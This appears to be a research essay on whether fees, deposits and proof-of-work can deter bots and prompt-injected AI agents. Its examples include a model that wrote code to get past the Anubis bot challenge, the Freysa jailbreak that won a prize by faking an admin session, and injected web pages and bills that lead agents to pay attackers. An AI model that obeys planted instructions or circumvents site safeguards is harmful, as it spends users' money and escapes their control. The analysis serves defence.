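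Anubis's early success may have had little to do with the computation it required. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites with different defences and sent twelve tools to visit them. Anubis stopped the three simple download programs, which can't run the JavaScript that delivers the puzzle. All three browser automation tools and all six AI web agents got past it. Anubis was sorting visitors by whether their software could run JavaScript, so it stopped a crawler only until its operator switched to a real browser. A 2025 post on the project's blog, *Sometimes CPU cores are odd*, conceded that the proof-of-work challenge "may have been a mistake", according to a comment in a discussion of the post started by rbanffy (2025).

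Later figures from kernel.org allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. The site gets about six million requests a day for pages showing individual code changes, and Anubis blocks about two-thirds of them, as Borisov reports in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*. Only about 2% of the requests probably come from people, according to It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*. Even if every person solves the puzzle, the two million requests that get through include 120,000 from people. A request from a person is therefore about three times as likely to get through as one from a bot, and a solved puzzle raises the chance that a request is human from 2% to 6%.

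The crawlers also collect data inefficiently. Anyone can copy the same data for free in one go, which takes the server about 200 seconds of processor time. Fetching the main repository's 1.48 million changes page by page takes the server 280 hours, yet crawlers do this and solve puzzles along the way. The inequality in the previous section assumed that attackers weigh costs against gains sensibly. An operator who ignores an easier way to get the same data may not react to a modest proof-of-work requirement at all.

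Some sites use reputation as Liu proposed. rubenwardy (2026), who runs a site for sharing computer-game add-ons on a £16-a-month server, has set Anubis to challenge only the most suspicious visitors, such as those from data centres, so most people never see a puzzle. But crawlers now often arrive through household connections. Magnus Viernickel (2026), who maintains a code server for the Haskell programming language, counted 1.4 million addresses behind one crawler in about a day and thought hijacked machines were involved. That crawler got past Anubis through a gap in a filter, without solving a puzzle. At another site, utzer (2026) reported 56,457 requests from 50,470 addresses in five minutes.

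These numbers are similar to the million hijacked machines that Laurie and Clayton could only assume, and at this scale reputation is of little use. At kernel.org, a scraper's address makes three or four requests and never returns, so Ryabitsev-Prime can identify it only when it's too late. Liu would require the harder proof-of-work from every new address, but on a public website this would also affect many human readers, whose addresses are new too.

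*Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the case closest to a cost gate for agents, in which a user's AI model, rather than a crawler, ran into Anubis. Zakaria was using the model to help with a change to the Linux kernel and asked it to read a discussion on kernel.org. When Anubis blocked it, the model wrote a program that solves the puzzle, with a real browser as a fallback. Zakaria did want the page, so the solved puzzle coincided with a real command, but Zakaria hadn't decided to spend any computation on it. The model treated the puzzle as an obstacle to its task and got past it, and it could presumably have done the same if the instruction to fetch a page had come from planted text.

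### Where proof-of-work succeeded

Proof-of-work has done much better in other uses. In Bitcoin, computers called miners collect recent payments into a block and hash it repeatedly, changing one number each time, until the result is small enough. The software adjusts the difficulty so that the network finds a new block about every ten minutes, however much computing power the miners have. Participants accept the chain of blocks that contains the most work. Anyone trying to erase an old payment would have to redo all the work since then and overtake everyone else.

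Bitcoin uses proof-of-work to settle which payments count and in what order, and digital signatures to show who authorized them. Only someone with the wallet's secret key can produce a valid signature, but if a thief steals the key and signs a payment, miners will add it to a block like any other. The amount of work isn't evidence of what the payer wanted either, because the miners do the computing.

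Proof-of-work also protects servers from overload. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a server sets a puzzle and commits resources to a connection only after the client has solved it. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, has offered a similar defense since 2023 for the websites inside it. When one of these sites is overloaded, it can ask visitors to solve puzzles and give priority to those who have done more work.

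The puzzles work because the harm comes from volume. One extra connection barely affects a server, so its operator can admit anyone who solves a puzzle without knowing whether they mean well. An attacker who needs a million connections has to solve a million puzzles. Anubis likewise saves kernel.org a good deal of computing by blocking two-thirds of requests, even if most of the visitors who get through are bots.

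An injected command to send $400 does all its damage at once. At Laurie and Clayton's cost of about a dollar per machine per day, a 346-second puzzle costs the thief 0.4 cents. The thief in the rent example expected $200 from the transfer, so a puzzle would have to keep one computer busy for more than 200 days to make it unprofitable. The tenant valued the assistant's help at $5 and would spend that much on computing in five days, long after the rent was due.

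Computation is an awkward substitute for a fee, even for the small, repeated actions that a fee can protect. In the earlier example, any fee between 1 and 25 cents would have kept attackers from sending messages through the agent and would not have put off users. If computing costs a dollar a day, one cent's worth takes more than fourteen minutes. A user might gladly pay a cent to send a message but refuse to wait that long. The wait matters less to an attacker, who can work on thousands of messages in parallel.

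### Effort that machines now supply

A gate could demand human effort, which for a long time was much harder to automate than hashing. CAPTCHAs ask visitors to do things that are easy for people but difficult for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out pictures of traffic lights. They never guaranteed that the person doing the work was the one who wanted access. By 2010, services were reselling the labour of people who solved CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand, or 0.1 cents each (Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*). This matches the highest price that Laurie and Clayton found for sending a spam email.

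Programs now do much of this work. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial solving services and found that they were almost perfect on tests that set a task, but passed Google's reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time on average. reCAPTCHA v3, the defence that held up best, judges the visitor's browser and behaviour without asking for any effort.

AI agents have made solving CAPTCHAs easier still. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that an agent called Halligan solved 60.7% of challenges across 26 types of CAPTCHA at 2.4 cents each, and describes breaking reCAPTCHA at no cost. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, two agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) got past every defence, including a CAPTCHA that stopped most of the other tools.

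Xu and Li propose to reverse the test on websites built for AI agents by setting reading questions that language models can answer and simple scripts can't. Eight models answered 96.5% correctly, using about 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question. A correct answer is evidence that a language model took part, but an agent following a planted instruction could give it as easily as any other agent.

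Writing has lost value as a signal too. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), studied job applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short projects. A cover letter tailored to the job used to take effort, so it could signal a worker's ability, as schooling does in Spence's model. They measured how closely each application fitted the job advertisement. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards.

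They then estimated a model of the market and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often than before, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The change in what employers would pay comes from the site's records, not the simulation.

Letters in this market stopped requiring work from the less able applicants, who were no more willing to do it than before. Something similar could happen to a gate that requires the tenant to type a sentence explaining each payment. The assistant can write a good explanation for paying the landlord $400, and an equally good one for paying a thief $400 if a planted email has tricked it into treating the thief's account as the landlord's account at a new bank.

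## Money as the price: postage, refundable deposits and paid verification

Requiring money avoids some of the problems with requiring computation. People can pay instantly, the owner of a slow phone pays no more than the owner of a fast computer, and the holder can refund the money. Much of the evidence on how such charges work comes from attempts between 2002 and 2011 to charge for email.

### What postage did to senders and readers

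Postage on email could make senders think more carefully before sending and show recipients which messages the senders thought important. *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam* (Kraut, Sunder and colleagues, 2005) reports two laboratory experiments that looked for both effects.

In the experiment, as the Yale Daily News described it, groups of participants, some of them Yale undergraduates, solved an electronic crossword and earned money for correct answers and speed. They could email each other questions and answers, with some paying a flat rate and others a small amount per message. Those who paid per message sent fewer messages to fewer people and read a larger share of the ones they received. They also earned less from the game, and Sunder thought the price of email might be the reason.

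Postage therefore reduced the number of messages, but recipients didn't take it as a sign that a message mattered. None of the crossword players were spammers, so the charge presumably suppressed at least some useful messages.

Ascher (2008), in *synthetic economy to tackle email overload*, quotes the summary of a test in a large company where employees could attach a virtual currency to their emails. The amount attached made a statistically significant difference to how quickly colleagues opened a message. The difference may still have been small, and the result may not apply to strangers, who know less about each other than colleagues do.

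A cost gate for an agent doesn't need anyone to interpret the price, since its software applies a rule. The crossword result would matter more if the gate passed paid requests to a person for a final decision, because that person might ignore the payment. The lower earnings matter in either case, as they suggest that a price also discourages commands worth giving.

### Goodmail and Bonded Sender

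Goodmail Systems, which launched in 2003, sold postage to bulk email senders. They paid what Goodmail called "a fraction of a penny" per message, and recipients saw a blue-ribbon icon that marked the message as trustworthy. According to Netimperative, its customers included Target and the White House.

The EFF, a digital rights group, worried that nonprofits with large mailing lists would have to pay or their email would not be delivered. AOL and Yahoo, the first big providers to join Goodmail, promised to keep their ordinary lists of approved senders, which required good mailing practices but no payment. This protected the nonprofits, but it also gave every company that followed those practices a free alternative to Goodmail.

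Yahoo ended its deal with Goodmail in February 2010 because it thought it could offer the same service itself, according to MediaPost's *Yahoo Ended Goodmail Systems Deal Early This Year*. Goodmail closed a year later. Its co-founder, Daniel Dreymann, blamed unsustainable losses and a buyer who withdrew at the last minute. Word to the Wise's *Goodmail shutting down* (2011) attributes the closure to a more basic problem, that most companies with good practices reached the inbox without Goodmail. Some of Goodmail's partners had trouble getting customers to use the service even when it was free.

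In the fee inequality, *B* was close to zero. Honest senders would not pay even a fraction of a cent for something they could get almost for free.

Bonded Sender, launched in 2002, came closer to a refundable deposit. *How Microsoft's Deal with Ironport's Bonded Sender Affects Bulk Emailers* (Roberts, 2004) describes its terms. A company that sent five million emails a month paid $750 to apply and $2,000 a year, and posted a $1,000 bond. After an outside organisation had checked the company's practices, its email bypassed the spam filters of Microsoft and thousands of other providers. If complaints rose above about one per million messages, Bonded Sender took $20 from the bond for each complaint and gave the money to a foundation. About 50 companies, including Amazon, had joined by May 2004.

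The bond was small for the amount of email it covered. A spammer who passed the checks, sent five million emails in the first month and lost the whole bond would have paid $3,750 in total, or 0.075 cents per email, of which the bond made up 0.02 cents. That total is fifteen times what spammers usually charged at the time, but below the highest price that Laurie and Clayton found. MediaPost's *Return Path Acquires Whitelist Company* reports that fines could never exceed the bond, and that Bonded Sender suspended companies that drew too many complaints. Losing access to so many inboxes was probably a bigger threat to Amazon than losing $1,000.

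Return Path, an email marketing firm, bought the scheme in 2005 and dropped the bond the following April (Gupta, 2006, *Return Path Drops Bond Requirement*). Its chief executive gave the reasons in a post on the blog Only Once, *Doing Well By Doing Good, Part III* (2006). Senders doubted the data behind the fines and couldn't tell why they had lost money. Purchasing departments didn't know how to post a bond or why they should. Email providers found that bonded companies still generated too many complaints.

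Return Path replaced the bond with stricter standards, based on reputation data from many sources, and removed a large number of senders. Microsoft then reported almost 90% fewer complaints about the companies that remained. The figure comes from the firm selling the new scheme, and nobody tried the stricter standards with the bond still in place. But the drop suggests that choosing senders by their record reduced complaints much more than holding $1,000 of their money did.

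A deposit also needs somebody to receive complaints. In 2008, two years after the bond ended, a developer of the spam filter SpamAssassin still thought that certified spammers should be reported so that they would have to pay, but couldn't find out how to report them (Apache, *too many FP's for RCVD_IN_BSP_TRUSTED*, 2008). The old complaints address led to a marketing page.

### The attention bond

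Bonded Sender charged a company according to complaints from the public as a whole. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an "attention bond" that lets each recipient decide whether a sender pays. The recipient names a sum, and a stranger must put that amount in escrow before a first message gets through. After reading the message, the recipient can keep the money or release it. In the version described in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004), the money goes back to the sender after a while if the recipient does nothing. Van Alstyne suggested two cents as a typical sum in a Boston University interview, *how to kill spam dead in its tracks*. A recipient who likes the sender can exempt later messages from the bond.

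In the model, a message that is read is worth *s* to the sender and *r* to the recipient. Sending it costs *c*<sub>s</sub> and reading it costs *c*<sub>r</sub>. The sender knows *s*, but the recipient learns *r* only by reading the message. If email carries no postage, the sender sends every message for which *s* > *c*<sub>s</sub>, including many that waste the recipient's time because *r* < *c*<sub>r</sub>.

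A flat tax of *t* per message moves the sender's threshold to

*s* > *c*<sub>s</sub> + *t*.

A tax on messages stops the ones that matter least to senders, whatever they're worth to recipients. If an old friend has less to gain from getting in touch than a seller of fake medicine has from an advertisement, a rising tax stops the friend's message first.

With a bond of *D* that the recipient keeps with probability *q*, the threshold becomes

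*s* > *c*<sub>s</sub> + *q* × *D*.

Everyone posts the same bond, *D*, but the chance that the recipient keeps it, *q*, can depend on the message. Suppose the bond is two cents, and the recipient keeps it from one old friend in a hundred and from nine sellers in ten. Writing then costs the friend 0.02 cents on average and the seller 1.8 cents. A misleading subject line doesn't help the seller, because the recipient decides after reading the message. Syracuse University describes another model, by the marketing researcher Thevaranjan and a colleague, in which bonds also do better than postage and reduce total unwanted email.

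Recipients won't always charge unwelcome senders more. Loder and colleagues assume that recipients maximize their own gain, so a recipient may take more from a welcome sender who can afford it. They show that unwelcome senders face the higher expected cost only if the two groups differ more in the average value of their messages to the recipient than in the most that a message can be worth to its sender.

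### How a bond can beat a perfect filter

Loder and colleagues claim that a bond can be better than a free filter that never makes a mistake. Such a filter blocks every message that isn't worth the recipient's time. Suppose an advertisement would waste 10 cents' worth of the recipient's time but is worth 50 cents to the advertiser. The filter would block it. If the advertiser instead posts a bond of 20 cents and the recipient keeps it, the recipient gains 10 cents and the advertiser gains 30.

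This doesn't always work. The table gives two invented cases that follow the model. In both, sending is free, the values are spread evenly over each range, and the recipient chooses the most profitable bond and always keeps it. All figures are in cents, and the gains are averages over every message that someone might want to send.

| | Senders have much to gain | Senders have little to gain |
|---|---|---|
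| Value to the sender | 0 to 10 | 0 to 2 |
| Value to the recipient, after the cost of reading | −4 to +1 | −6 to +4 |
| Recipient's gain with a perfect filter | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Recipient's best bond | 5.75 | 1.5 |
| Recipient's gain with that bond | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Joint gain with the filter | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Joint gain with the bond | 2.7 | 0.2 |

In the first case, recipients lose 1.5 cents on average by reading a message, and many senders will pay 5.75 cents to have one read. In the second, senders can't offer enough to make up for the bad messages, so the filter is better. *Curing Spam* (Van Alstyne, 2007) repeated the claim that even an imperfect market could create more value than a perfect filter.

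The result doesn't apply to theft from the tenant's wallet. A bond works well for attention because it lets people sell a few seconds of it, which they are willing to do. A thief who takes $400 gains no more than the tenant loses, so no payment between them could leave both better off. A perfect filter would be a better defence against theft, and a deposit is worth considering only because no such filter exists.

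### Why a recipient would give the money back

The recipient could keep every bond after the messages arrive and waive future bonds for senders worth hearing from again. The bond would then be a fee and would discourage the same messages a tax would.

Loder and colleagues give several reasons for recipients to limit the bonds they demand and keep. Returning the money shows a sender that the recipient is interested, which helps if they hope to do business. A recipient known for returning bonds will hear from people who couldn't otherwise afford the risk. Senders with limited time will choose recipients who ask for less. And two people who expect to write to each other often will find it simpler to stop exchanging bonds.

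All four reasons depend on a possible future relationship or on other people finding out. They apply well to a stranger with a business proposal but hardly at all to a single bank transfer. Loder and colleagues also consider giving claimed bonds to a charity or the government, so that recipients would gain nothing by calling a good message spam. Bonded Sender similarly gave its fines to a foundation.

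### A deposit on the rent

In the rent example, no fee could deter the thief, who expected to gain $200, without also deterring the tenant, who valued the assistant's help at $5. A deposit can do so if the thief is much more likely to lose it. Let *q*<sub>a</sub> be the attacker's chance of losing the deposit and *q*<sub>u</sub> the honest user's. With *p*, *G* and *B* as before, a deposit *D* separates the two if

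*p* × *G* / *q*<sub>a</sub> < *D* < *B* / *q*<sub>u</sub>.

Suppose an honest tenant would lose the deposit once in 1,000 times and a thief nine times in ten. The thief expects to gain $200, so the deposit must be more than $200 divided by 0.9, or about $222, to keep the thief out. The assistant's help is worth $5 to the tenant, so the deposit must be less than $5 divided by 0.001, or $5,000, for the tenant to come out ahead on average. A $40 deposit would be too small, because the thief would lose only $36 on average.

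The range of suitable deposits depends heavily on who decides which transfers were legitimate. Since $200 is forty times $5, a suitable deposit exists only if the attacker is more than forty times as likely as the user to lose it. With the figures above, the attacker is 900 times as likely. If honest users lost their deposits once in 50 times, the range would shrink to between $222 and $250, and if they lost them once in 40 times, no deposit would work.

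Somebody therefore has to judge transfers accurately afterward, which is harder than judging email. Someone who reads an unwanted advertisement knows at once that it was unwanted. A tenant who reports a transfer as fraudulent may be right, but may also have paid the wrong Novak by mistake or regret the payment. The judge would have a record of what the agent did, but an injected command can leave a record very much like that of a real one. If tenants received the thief's deposit after a successful complaint, they would also have a reason to complain about legitimate transfers.

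Honest users also need enough money to cover the deposits. The gate has to hold each deposit until a victim would have noticed a theft, which could take weeks. If each deposit were $222 and the gate held it for a month, the bookkeeper with 300 invoices a month would have $66,600 tied up. If that money could otherwise earn 5% a year, the delay would cost about $275 a month, and deposits lost by mistake would add about $67. The total is less than the $600 the bookkeeper would pay with a $2 fee per invoice, but many small firms don't have $66,600 to spare. A tenant with $450 in the bank couldn't pay $400 in rent and the deposit as well. A tenant who has the money may still refuse to risk $222 to save a few minutes, no matter how likely they are to get it back.

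The calculation also assumes that the attacker's own money is at risk, and critics of the attention bond doubted exactly that.

### Fake banks and hijacked machines

In *Attention Bonds* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2008), John Levine thought that the bond's supporters expected criminals to follow the rules. He predicted that criminals would set up fake banks to issue worthless bonds, and would trick people into writing to them so that they could keep the bond money. Email also could not reliably show who had sent a message, so bonds could go to or from the wrong people.

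Levine also objected to the cost of bonds. PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day at the time, and bonds on one email in a hundred would have required roughly a thousand times as many. A bond of a couple of dollars would also have taken a large part of a week's spending money from someone in an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who probably had no bank account anyway.

The objection about volume is weaker for AI agents. A gate would charge only for consequential actions, which are far rarer than emails, and a transfer already passes through a bank or payment company that could hold the deposit. But the trick of attracting bonds would still be a risk. If a payee could claim the deposit by calling a payment illegitimate, a dishonest one would try to attract payments in order to dispute them.

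Levine also argued that a system able to identify senders reliably wouldn't need bonds, because it could judge senders by reputation. Loder and colleagues expected reliable identification to be part of any realistic solution, but pointed out that a spammer can keep creating new identities, each of them real and none with a bad record. A bond makes every new identity expensive to misuse. That is a good reason to ask strangers for bonds, but the tenant isn't a stranger to the assistant. If the software could establish that the order came from the tenant, a deposit would add no evidence about who gave the order.

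Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, agreed that Van Alstyne had made a strong case for bonds but thought they might be unworkable because of hijacked computers, which had also undermined proof-of-work. If a virus controls a computer whose owner has set aside money for bonds, the spammer can post bonds with the owner's money and lose nothing when recipients keep them.

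Charging money arguably limits spam better than proof-of-work does, because an account can run out of money, while a machine can do new computation every day. Suppose a spammer controls a million machines, as Laurie and Clayton assumed, and each owner has $10 set aside. If every recipient keeps a two-cent bond, each machine can send 500 emails before the account is empty. The total would be 500 million emails, about 1% of the spam that the world received in a single day in 2004. The owners would also notice the missing money and have a reason to clean their machines.

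This answer doesn't help the tenant much, because the thief needs only one deposit, whereas a spammer needs millions. The assistant could post that deposit from the tenant's wallet, just as it could pay a fee.

### Twitter's paid badge

Twitter (now X) began a much larger trial of paid verification in November 2022, when it started selling its blue badge for $7.99 a month. Previously, the badge meant that the company had checked who was behind a well-known account. Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, argued that the charge would defeat bots by making them far more expensive to run. If Twitter caught an account spamming, the owner would lose the badge and the money they had paid, so the fee worked a little like a deposit.

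Within a day or so, people had bought badges for accounts that imitated companies and celebrities. One account posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free, and the real company apologised for the confusion. Twitter suspended sales after a few days. When it resumed sales in December, it required a phone number and reviewed accounts before giving them the badge.

Musk's argument made some sense for bots run in bulk. Someone with 10,000 accounts would have to pay almost $80,000 a month to give them all badges. But an impersonator needs only one badge, and $7.99 was very little to pay for the attention that the false Eli Lilly account received. Unlike the old badge, which confirmed who was speaking, the new one showed only that somebody had paid, which the impersonator could do as easily as the company.

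Attackers kept paying for X's verification badge. In July 2024 the European Commission stated in preliminary findings that anyone could buy the badge and that malicious actors were abusing it to deceive people. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because of the badge. The Commission's findings don't include the share of paid accounts that are bots, and the fee may well have kept many cheap bots from getting a badge. But X also shows replies from paying accounts more prominently. An extra benefit like this can attract the people a fee should keep out, because prominence is probably worth more to someone promoting a scam than to someone chatting with friends.

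### Where a small charge stopped abuse

A charge clearly worked in the case of internet domain names. The companies that register names for customers used to have five days to cancel a new registration for a full refund, which in effect made the price a refundable deposit. Speculators used this to register millions of names and fill their web pages with advertisements. They kept the few names that attracted enough visitors and returned the rest, a practice known as domain tasting.

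In 2008 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, began charging 20 cents for each cancelled domain registration beyond a modest allowance. In August 2009 it reported that cancellations had fallen from a peak of more than 15 million a month to about two million. A rule that took effect in April 2009 raised the charge to several dollars, and monthly cancellations then fell to under 60,000, more than 99% below the peak.

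Domain tasting suited a fee in almost every way. A typical name earned the speculator so little that even 20 cents was more than most were worth. The speculators paid the fee themselves, while ordinary customers rarely cancelled a name within five days, and the allowance covered those who did. The number of cancellations was enough to identify the abuse without judging motives, but a thief who wants a single $400 transfer leaves no such pattern.

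## Attackers who pay, and attackers who spend the user's money

The charge on cancelled domain names worked partly because the speculators had to pay it themselves. A cost gate for AI agents likewise relies on whoever is behind a command paying the fee. An attacker who does pay may still consider the fee a good investment. Often the attacker won't pay, because someone who controls an agent with a wallet can spend somebody else's money.

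### 482 paid messages

The game Freysa provides a rare record of attackers who had to pay for every attempt. Its developers released it on 22 November 2024 and challenged the public to persuade a language model to send them a cryptocurrency prize. The model could call one function to approve a transfer and another to reject it, and its instructions were never to send the money. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78% with each message, and 70% of the fees went into the prize.

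Over about a week, 195 people sent 482 messages. The last one won $47,316.05 for a player called p0pular.eth. It cost $449.22 according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, and $444.36 according to Willison (2024), *0xfreysa/agent*, which also gives what seems to be the winning text. The message imitated the start of a new session with administrator access, told the model that the approval function was for incoming money, and offered to contribute $100. The model called the function to accept the contribution, and that call sent the entire prize to the player.

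At $449.22, a message was worth sending if its chance of winning was better than 0.95%. The observed success rate was 1 in 482, or 0.21%, and at that rate the last message would have been worth only $98 on average. But one success is far too few to establish a rate, and the messages surely didn't all have the same chance. Someone with a new trick could reasonably have put its chance well above 1%.

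The price increase also deterred players less than it might seem. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, the prize started at $3,000, so a player sending the first $10 message needed a 1 in 300 chance of winning to break even. By the end, the fee had grown about 45-fold and the prize almost 16-fold, so the chance needed to break even had not quite tripled.

Players as a group lost money. If the prize started at $3,000, the other $44,316 was 70% of the fees, so players paid about $63,000 in total. Adding up the message prices from the published formula gives only about $53,000. (Players paid in ether, and changes in its dollar price may explain some of the gap.) Both totals exceed the prize, but that didn't protect it, because each player decided separately whether to pay. The winner could have sent ten messages at the final price for less than a tenth of the prize.

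### Who was still playing at $449

The rising price seems to have changed who played. *Tricking an AI Out of $50,000* describes people sending messages like "hi" when the fee was about $10, and trying more inventive deceptions as it rose. Bitcoinist reports that the winner already had a reputation for solving cryptocurrency puzzles. The Block reports that the developers cut the maximum fee to $20 for a second game because the cost of the first had scared many people away. A player won that game in a similar way and collected $12,920.

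This is what the fee inequality predicts. An attempt is worth *p* × *G* to an attacker, so when everyone is after the same *G*, a fee deters people with a low *p* and leaves those most likely to succeed. But this doesn't prove that the price caused the pattern, because later players were also competing for more money and had had longer to study the model's instructions and the game's code, which were public.

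Such a fee can remove nearly all attackers and still prevent few thefts. Suppose 1,000 casual attackers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the tenant's $400, and ten skilled ones each have a 1 in 20 chance. An attempt is worth an average of 4 cents to a casual attacker and $20 to a skilled one, so if every attempt cost $2, only the skilled ones would still try. The number of attackers would fall by 99%, but the expected number of thefts would fall only from 0.6 to 0.5. An operator who judged the fee by the number of blocked attempts would therefore overestimate how much theft it prevented.

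Freysa is limited evidence about ordinary attacks. Its players broke no rules, some probably paid for fun, and they got 15% of the fees back. They could also read the agent's instructions first, which a thief who plants text in an email usually can't do. Nobody had a legitimate reason to want the transfer, so all 482 payments came from people trying to make the agent do what it shouldn't. The game therefore shows that people will pay to attack an agent, but not how a fee would separate them from honest users.

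Prizes also shape how attackers behave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition with a $171,800 prize pool that rewarded participants partly for how many times they broke an agent, so they had a reason to repeat any trick that worked. That incentive is closer to the one in ordinary crime than Freysa's was, because Freysa ended at the first success.

In another contest, attackers targeted a payment agent in a simulated bank, where an authorization layer separate from the model controlled the agent's access to the money. *APort Vault* (2026) reports 853 attacks at the hardest level, and nobody claimed its $5,000 prize. The prize was about a tenth of Freysa's and may have attracted less effort. The comparison is still useful because Freysa's money was safe only as long as the model wasn't fooled, however much each attempt cost.

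### One page, many agents

A spammer needs enormous volume, so even a tiny charge per email adds up. But an attacker who injects commands into AI agents can recover the cost of a whole campaign with one success. Even if each agent that obeyed yielded $200 on average, an attacker who spent $1,000 spreading a planted instruction would make a profit by the sixth.

Attackers may not need to send the instruction at all. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documents attackers who filled their pages with search keywords so that AI agents would find them. Such a page costs the same to prepare whether ten agents read it or 10,000.

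*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend and gain by deceiving agents that trade shares on the news. A language model can write a false story for less than a cent, and each additional agent that reads it costs the attacker nothing. In a simulation on past market data, one story moved about $16,000 of orders per agent. An attacker who traded ahead of those orders would make about $10 per agent. If a news feed charged $1,000 to publish a story, the attacker would need about 100 agents to recover the fee.

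A charge on reading or publishing therefore has to be large compared with what an attacker could take from the whole audience, not just from one victim. Honest authors would have to pay it too, and most web pages have no obvious point at which to collect it. A charge on the transfer avoids the problem of audience size because it applies again for every victim. But by then the assistant has already taken in the thief's instruction, and it has access to the tenant's wallet, so it could pay the charge with the tenant's money.

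### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program that misuses its authority on somebody else's behalf is called a "confused deputy". Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

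An attacker can't spend the user's money directly, but an agent with access to the user's wallet can, and it may do so because of instructions in an email. If the gate then charges $2, the agent pays from the same wallet.

The fee inequality needs only a small change to cover this case. Let *b* be the share of the fee that the attacker bears. The attacker goes ahead whenever

*p* × *G* > *b* × *F*.

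In Freysa, *b* was 1. When the assistant pays from the tenant's wallet, *b* is 0, and the attacker goes ahead at any fee the wallet can cover. Lim objected to attention bonds because spammers with hijacked machines had the same advantage. Those spammers had to infect a computer first, whereas the tenant deliberately gave the assistant the wallet.

The payment also stops carrying information. If the assistant pays the $2 for every transfer, whether genuine or planted, the likelihood ratio is one.

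The ratio could even fall below one. An assistant that tries to save its user money might decline the fee for some genuine transfers, while a planted instruction can include a reason to pay it, such as a deadline or a penalty for late rent.

Replacing the fee with a deposit doesn't help, because the thief posts it with the tenant's money. The previous section put the thief's chance of losing the deposit at nine in ten, but that no longer matters when the deposit isn't the thief's. Once the tenant reports the theft, the gate can either keep the deposit, so the tenant pays twice, or return it, so nobody has lost anything by posting it.

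All of this assumes the assistant would pay without objecting. If models were careful enough with their users' money, they might notice that something was wrong when the gate required a fee.

### How careful agents are with money

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested how well models spend a client's money. They gave 12 models 80 tasks each, in which the model had to buy data from simulated sellers within a budget and report its expenses. The payments were real but small, often a tenth of a cent. Some sellers set traps, such as quoting more than the listed price or asking the agent to pay twice for the same purchase.

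Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once. Agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases where a seller repeated a charge, and they accepted 60 of 343 inflated quotes. The best models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, each completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error, and GPT-6 Astra avoided all the traps it met. GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the 26 tasks that involved dishonest sellers.

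Two models from the same family responded differently to repeat charges. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine it encountered, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. In one task, both had already bought a company filing for $0.001 when the seller asked for another payment. Sonnet paid it and finished the task for a total of $0.013. Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for $0.010, for a total of $0.022. Although Sonnet spent less, it failed the task because it had paid twice.

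That result is evidence against the idea that a fee will make an agent reconsider an action. When the amounts are this small, paying an unjustified charge can be the cheaper way to finish a job. The gate's $2 fee is much larger, and agents might take more care over it, but it is still a minor expense in completing a $400 transfer.

The results are limited because each model attempted each task only once. BlockRun, where Chen and colleagues work, also has an interest in the results because it operates the service the agents ran through. The traps came from sellers' prices, invoices and deliveries, not from hidden instructions, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would pay a fee for an injected command. But in the benchmark, agents let repeat charges through almost half the time, even though they could have detected them by checking their own receipts.

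### When the fee is the attack

If agents routinely had to pay before acting, they would treat a demand for payment as normal, and attackers could make false demands. One page that Zscaler found already contains such a demand. It is disguised as documentation for Python software and blames an error on the developer's missing licence key. Instructions outside the visible part of the page tell AI agents to fix the error by buying a key for $3. An agent that pays receives a fake key generated by the page.

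Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models with no real money at risk. Four of the models paid, two of them versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. It is unclear whether the page ever fooled a real agent. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these were for larger amounts and may have come from earlier scams. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the same site also tried to scam human developers.

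A $3 licence fee and a $2 gate fee look much alike to an agent. Software outside the model could stop false fees by allowing fee payments only to the gate's own account, but the protection would come from restricting payees, not from the size of the fee.

Attackers also hide injections in tasks where the user has asked for a payment. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to read the bill to learn the amount and the account, and an attacker has added a request to send the same amount to another account as a service charge. A defence that only allows the tools a task requires won't stop this, because paying a bill requires the tool for sending money.

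A gate that charged for each transfer would collect two fees in this case, and a user who checked the receipts might later notice the extra one. If the attacker instead replaced the account number on the bill, the gate would collect one fee for one transfer, as the user expected.

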